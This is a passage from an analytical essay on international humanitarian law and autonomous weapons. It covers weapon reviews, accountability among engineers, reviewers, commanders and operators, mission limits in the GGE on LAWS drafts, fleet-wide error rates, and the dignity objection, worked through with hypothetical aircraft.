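Secrecy makes other failures harder to find. States have good reasons to hide a weapon's weaknesses, and Article 36 doesn't oblige them to publish their findings, though parties to the Protocol should share their review procedures. Buchan notes that confidentiality leads people to doubt whether states review weapons rigorously, or at all. Some states are more open. According to Lawand and colleagues, most American legal reviews were unclassified and available on request, whereas DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon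 has disclosed little about how it applies Directive 3000.09. A ministry could at least publish how many weapons it reviewed each year and how many it approved, restricted or refused. These figures would reveal almost nothing to an enemy, and a body that had never refused or restricted a weapon would need to explain why.

The most serious sign is that nobody reports back after the weapon enters service. The draft elements would require states to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law, but this works only when someone suspects a violation. In the earlier example, 10 of version B's 9,320 attacks were on people who were out of the fight, and nothing in the log distinguished them from the rest. Reviewers who watched a random sample of 100 films would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing any of those 10 attacks. For a 95 per cent chance, they would need to watch about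 2,400 films, which would take 20 hours at 30 seconds a film.

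## Where rules written for human judgement fail for machines

Suppose the reviewers do find one of those ten films, in which version B, the aircraft that attacks armed people, kills an unconscious man with a rifle beneath him. Engineers can trace the mistake to the recogniser and correct it, but they can't determine whether anyone broke the law or who is accountable for the man's death. A tighter requirement would not have settled those questions either.

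### Who answers for a strike

International humanitarian law binds states, armed groups and people, so an aircraft that fails a requirement has not committed a crime. When an engineer reports that version B "complied", the word means only that the aircraft met a requirement. Its commander may still have broken the law, for example by launching it over a field hospital.

The usual reply is that a person always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The ICRC insists on this in its position paper, while noting that some supporters describe autonomous weapons as making decisions. Machines can do technical tasks, but people remain accountable for judging whether the results are good enough for a lawful attack. Sari (2026) makes a similar point about the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, which defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment it reserves to the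 operator. On this view, version B is an instrument, like a rifle.

That settles who acted, but not whether anyone is to blame. At least five people contributed to the unconscious man's death:

| Person | Contribution | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Trained the recogniser on too few images of unconscious people | It met the state's requirement |
| Staff officer | Accepted a failure rate of 1 in 100 | The reviewers approved the figure |
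| Reviewer | Approved the aircraft | The trials supported the figure |
| Commander | Chose an area that artillery had recently shelled | No condition ruled it out |
| Operator | Launched the aircraft | The operator never saw the man |

All five defences could be true. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and nobody in the table wanted to kill a helpless man. Holding the state responsible is easier, because Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to compensate for violations. But if all five people took reasonable care, the state's lawyers can argue that the death was an accident rather than a violation.

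Governments that consider the existing law sufficient can reasonably answer that soldiers also make honest mistakes, and courts don't punish them for it. After a strike by version B, investigators have more people to question and more records to check than after a rifle shot. The Protocol also holds commanders responsible if they had information about their subordinates' violations and failed to act. But an aircraft isn't a subordinate, so that rule doesn't clearly cover a commander who ignores a known fault in one.

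*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) mentions proposals to cover such cases through a form of commander's liability or through Rebecca Crootof's idea of "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong that normally leads to compensation, so the dead man's family might receive some even if no court could convict anyone.

The engineer is the hardest to hold responsible. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026) found that the government experts' 2026 report places few direct obligations on companies that develop autonomous functions. A state can partly make up for this by requiring, in the purchase contract, a record of who set each limit, when, and on what evidence. The record wouldn't prove guilt, but it would make it harder for anyone in the table to blame someone else.

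Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the experts in March that responsibility can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. Version B's operator controlled where and when the aircraft flew, but not whom it attacked.

### Between launch and strike

A rifleman judges his target seconds before he fires, but Version B's operator may do so 30 minutes before the strike, without having seen anyone in the area. By then the enemy unit may have accepted a ceasefire, or friendly troops may have surrounded it and started to arrange its surrender. Killing its soldiers would then gain nothing, although it might have been necessary when the aircraft took off.

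Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous aircraft begins. If it begins when the aircraft selects someone to strike, no human assesses whether the attack is lawful at that moment. The ICRC therefore treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. It cites treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine. On this view, the user must be sure at activation that every possible strike will be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. No aircraft could meet that standard if it were taken literally, since even an excellent recognition system sometimes misses a surrender. The standard makes more sense as a duty to restrict the mission until the user can foresee what is likely to happen.

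Restricting an attack's duration and area helps. Suppose that in any minute there is a 2 per cent chance of a change that would make the attack pointless or unlawful. The probability that the operator's original judgement still holds would be 55 per cent after 30 minutes, but 90 per cent after 5 minutes. With 20 armed people per square kilometre, the aircraft might attack any of 80 people in its present four-square-kilometre area. In a single square kilometre there would be only 20, and an operator could look at them all on a screen before launch.

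The December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS would have states limit these same variables, but it leaves a great deal for them to decide:

| Measure in the draft elements | What each state still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Every figure |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects" | The size of the perimeter |
| Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or a similar mechanism | How quickly, and whether an operator can recall the weapon at all |
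| A human assessment of legal obligations | When to make it, and what the person must have seen |
| No significant change to the mission by the system without human intervention | What counts as significant |

An army could let an aircraft loiter over a whole province for a week and still say it had limited the area and the time. The text's general requirement that users be able to adequately anticipate the effects would count against such a mission, but no numerical limit in the text would rule it out.

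Later drafts still lacked the numbers, and by July 2026 the text no longer included the restriction to military objects, a change the ICRC criticised in its working paper. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates on 3 September that the text now used "material" because words such as "substantially" were ambiguous, though "material" does not set a threshold either.

The experts also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript. The United Nations transcript of the 4 September meeting records Turkey's statement that neither term creates a new legal standard or requires constant, direct human control. A week later, Russia wanted to leave the forms and methods of control to each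 state, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028, so version B's maker will have to work without an agreed figure for some time.

The chair gave more practical help on 4 September by distinguishing two kinds of mission. In the first, the attack's planners have identified a particular group of targets, such as a formation. In the second, they name a class of targets and the system determines which members to attack. Suppose an operator watches six tanks on a road and sends version A, the aircraft that attacks armoured vehicles, after those six. A person has judged each target, and only the last few minutes before the attack are uncertain. If the operator instead sends it to find any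 tank within an area of 4 square kilometres, nobody has judged the tank it finds. The chair's reading keeps the second kind of mission within the experts' description of an autonomous weapon and seems to leave the first outside it.

Such limits make surprises rarer, but they don't help the aircraft respond to one. Limiting the flight to one minute would avoid nearly all surprises, but it would also leave an army little reason to buy an autonomous aircraft.

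### Weighing and thinking again

Lawyers judge proportionality by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available. The disproportion test for unnecessary suffering requires a similar judgement, because it compares wounds with military gain. Both tests depend on a person who can weigh different kinds of things against each other and reconsider when the facts change. The Protocol also requires an attacker to call off or pause a strike once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, a duty that depends on a person recognising either fact.

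A commander can do some of the weighing in advance by setting a ceiling on civilian deaths. Experts disagree about the right number, but the commander can choose one and defend it. It is harder to arrange for that decision to be reconsidered after launch. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous aircraft to destroy enemy tanks and accepts a fairly high ceiling because the tanks are leading an assault. After launch the assault collapses, and one crew uses its tank to tow a lorry full of wounded soldiers out of the fighting. Anyone watching would see that destroying the tank now achieves much less and could kill people who are *hors de combat*. The aircraft still detects a tank and applies the same ceiling. Engineers could program it to hold fire when a tank is towing something, but that rule would not cover the next unforeseen situation.

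*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the German Bundestag's research service, makes a similar distinction. It says that people can do some of the weighing beforehand, but that decisions that depend on the situation at the time raise legal and ethical concerns, and that autonomous weapons reach their limits when the legal weighing is complex.

Some judgements are as hard for soldiers as for machines. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he wants to sell them for personal gain, he remains protected, but if he is helping the enemy, he may be attacked while he does it. His movements would look the same in both cases, whether to the best camera or to a sentry with binoculars. When there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires that they be treated as one, and engineers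 can program this rule as an instruction to hold fire.

Better software may also learn to recognise what the tank crew is doing. AI models are improving quickly at interpreting unfamiliar scenes, so it would be unwise to base the whole objection on their current limits. Even then, it would be difficult to review a strike afterwards. An investigator can ask a commander for reasons and judge whether they were reasonable, but the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its choice.

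The ICRC argues that using a system whose output people cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to blind firing, which would make the weapon unlawful in itself. This is convincing about prediction, because nobody can limit effects they can't foresee, but less convincing about explanation. If a recogniser fails once in 1,000 well-designed trials, an army can direct it at lawful targets more reliably than an old howitzer that everyone understands, even if nobody can explain the recogniser.

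For version A, the safest arrangement is to have a person reconsider the attack. If the scene contains anything unlike what appeared in the trials, the aircraft should send an image to the operator and wait, and if the radio fails, it should not attack. The army would miss some good attacks, particularly when the enemy jams the link.

### One error in every aircraft

Suppose an army carries out 20,000 strikes with version B and 0.5 per cent of them, or 100, are wrongful. Soldiers with the same error rate would also make about 100 mistakes, but for many reasons, such as tiredness, fear or bad light. Every aircraft runs the same software, so all 100 of version B's mistakes may have the same cause. For example, if the recogniser mistakes stretcher poles for rifles, most of the victims will be medics.

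Uncertainty about the error rate also matters more in a fleet than in a large force of soldiers. Careful and careless soldiers partly balance one another, but 20,000 copies of the same program share one error rate. If the reviewers' estimate of 0.5 per cent reflects an even chance that the rate is 0.1 or 0.9 per cent, the army would commit either 20 wrongful strikes or 180.

Lawyers normally judge each attack separately. Before each launch, the operator can truthfully say that the strike has a 99.5 per cent chance of being lawful, and an investigator who examines the launches one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. But a general who orders 20,000 such strikes can be almost certain that dozens will be unlawful. Weapons reviewers can consider the total, because they assess the weapon in its normal use, but no rule limits the number of foreseeable mistakes.

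The best reply to the worry that autonomous aircraft will all make the same error is that one update can correct them all, while no army can retrain thousands of soldiers overnight. But the number of deaths before the update depends on how often investigators recognise a wrongful strike. If they recognise each one with probability *q*, the army will carry out an average of 1/*q* wrongful strikes, up to and including the first one they recognise. That average is 2 if they recognise half, 10 if they recognise a tenth, and 100 if they recognise 1 in 100.

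The army can also limit how far a fault spreads before anyone looks for it:

*No version of the software shall carry out more than 400 strikes until investigators have watched the film of every one. If they find that a software fault caused a wrongful strike, all aircraft running that version shall stay on the ground until reviewers approve a correction.*

At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, 400 strikes would include two wrongful ones on average, with an 87 per cent chance of at least one. Watching the films, at 30 seconds each, would take a little over three hours. The rule works only if the mistake is visible on film and investigators can find its cause. Conn et al. (2025) warn that an error in one component of a weapon can set off errors in others, and that this becomes more complex as components are added. In the kind of network that Sari describes in EJIL: Talk!, the fault might lie in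 a distant sensor or program rather than in the aircraft that fired.

The effects of a swarm are harder to forecast. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm whose behaviour people can describe only in probabilities. Gunners also rely on probabilities, so using them can't by itself make a weapon unlawful. The objection is much stronger when nobody knows the probabilities, which is likely if the swarm's aircraft react to one another in ways the trials never covered.

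### Whether machines would cause less suffering

Supporters of autonomous weapons think that these objections compare machines with an ideal soldier. The Bundestag paper, which does not consider such weapons inherently unlawful, reports their argument that machines are precise and fast, and make fewer human errors. A machine also has no life to protect, so it can risk waiting. Shany and Shereshevsky cite an article by Lena Trabucco and Kevin Heller, which suggests that people in the debate tend to play down human limitations.

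Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons already have big advantages and can significantly reduce harm, according to the United Nations transcript. It said it had heard no convincing argument for new prohibitions. The United States also argues that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. An advantage of their position is that the old rules apply to any technology, so an army can't escape them by inventing something new.

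Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 10 per cent of the people they meet who are out of the fight, and version B of the aircraft attacks 5 per cent. Among 200 such people, soldiers would attack 20 and the aircraft would attack 10. Anyone who wants to ban version B has to justify the ten extra attacks that would happen if soldiers were used instead. A comparison with artillery could favour the aircraft even more, since shell fragments hit everyone nearby, including the wounded.

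But version B may also be so cheap that the army attacks far more often. If its aircraft meet 600 rather than 200 people who are out of the fight, they will wrongly attack 30, more than the soldiers did. Anyone claiming that machines reduce suffering therefore needs figures for both the number of attacks and the error rate, and no government seems to have published both for a weapon like this.

Even if the machines reduced suffering, states might still need clearer rules. Austria warned the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law. One army might require an operator to see each person before an attack, while another might require only a valid order to launch. Both could sincerely say they were applying existing law.

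### The dignity objection

Some critics would reject version B even if it made fewer mistakes than any soldier, because they consider it an indignity to be killed by a machine that can't understand suffering or death. In its simple form, this objection is too broad, because it would also rule out artillery. A shell can't understand suffering either, and the gunner may never see the people it kills.

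Shany and Shereshevsky offer a better version of the objection. They accept that machines may follow the law more closely than soldiers do, but they value the human freedom to hold back. The laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy fighters but don't oblige them to. A soldier who sees a terrified teenager firing wildly may decide to let him live, whereas an autonomous weapon systematically uses all the force the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky consider the freedom to hold back fundamental to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war.

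An engineer could program restraint, for example by making version B spare anyone who looks very young. That would save lives, but the mercy would come from a general policy, without anyone choosing to spare that particular boy. A harder objection is that the same freedom that lets one soldier spare an enemy lets another murder a prisoner in revenge, and a machine has no desire for revenge. Whether human choice makes war more humane overall depends partly on how often soldiers do each, which nobody knows.

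The dignity objection does not fit well under the unnecessary-suffering rule. Reviewers apply that rule to injuries and deaths, and a wound is no worse because a program chose the victim, who may not know whether a program or a person did. The French term *maux superflus* is broad enough for a lawyer to argue that indignity is a superfluous harm, but states have not used the rule in this way. The fear that a circling aircraft causes is a better candidate for superfluous harm because people do suffer it, but a remotely controlled aircraft would cause much the same fear.

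The Martens clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience, suits the objection better. The version in the December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS expressly protects combatants as well as civilians. But it is disputed whether the clause can forbid a weapon by itself, and it is hard to prove what the public conscience demands. Around 100 countries backed binding rules in November, which suggests widespread unease, but they could equally want a new treaty because they don't think existing law already contains the ban. The ICRC's position paper leaves out the clause, ethics and accountability, so its legal case against targeting people does not depend on any of them.

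Shany and Shereshevsky find some basis for requiring human control in the general principles of humanitarian law, and more in human rights law. They argue that human rights law could take priority on concerns that the drafters of humanitarian law never anticipated. Few armies are likely to accept that priority in combat. In policing, however, human rights law already permits force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. The ICRC warns that security forces may start using autonomous weapons built to attack people, which would probably be incompatible with those rules.

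At present, the dignity objection is a reason to make a new rule, and a reviewer would struggle to reject version B on that ground alone. No trial can measure indignity, but a state that accepts the objection can write a simple requirement: *the aircraft shall attack a person only after an operator has seen that person and chosen to attack.* Even then, the operator may defer too readily to the machine's recommendations, a worry that Shany and Shereshevsky note among critics of military AI. An operator who approves every attack within a second has not used the freedom to hold back.
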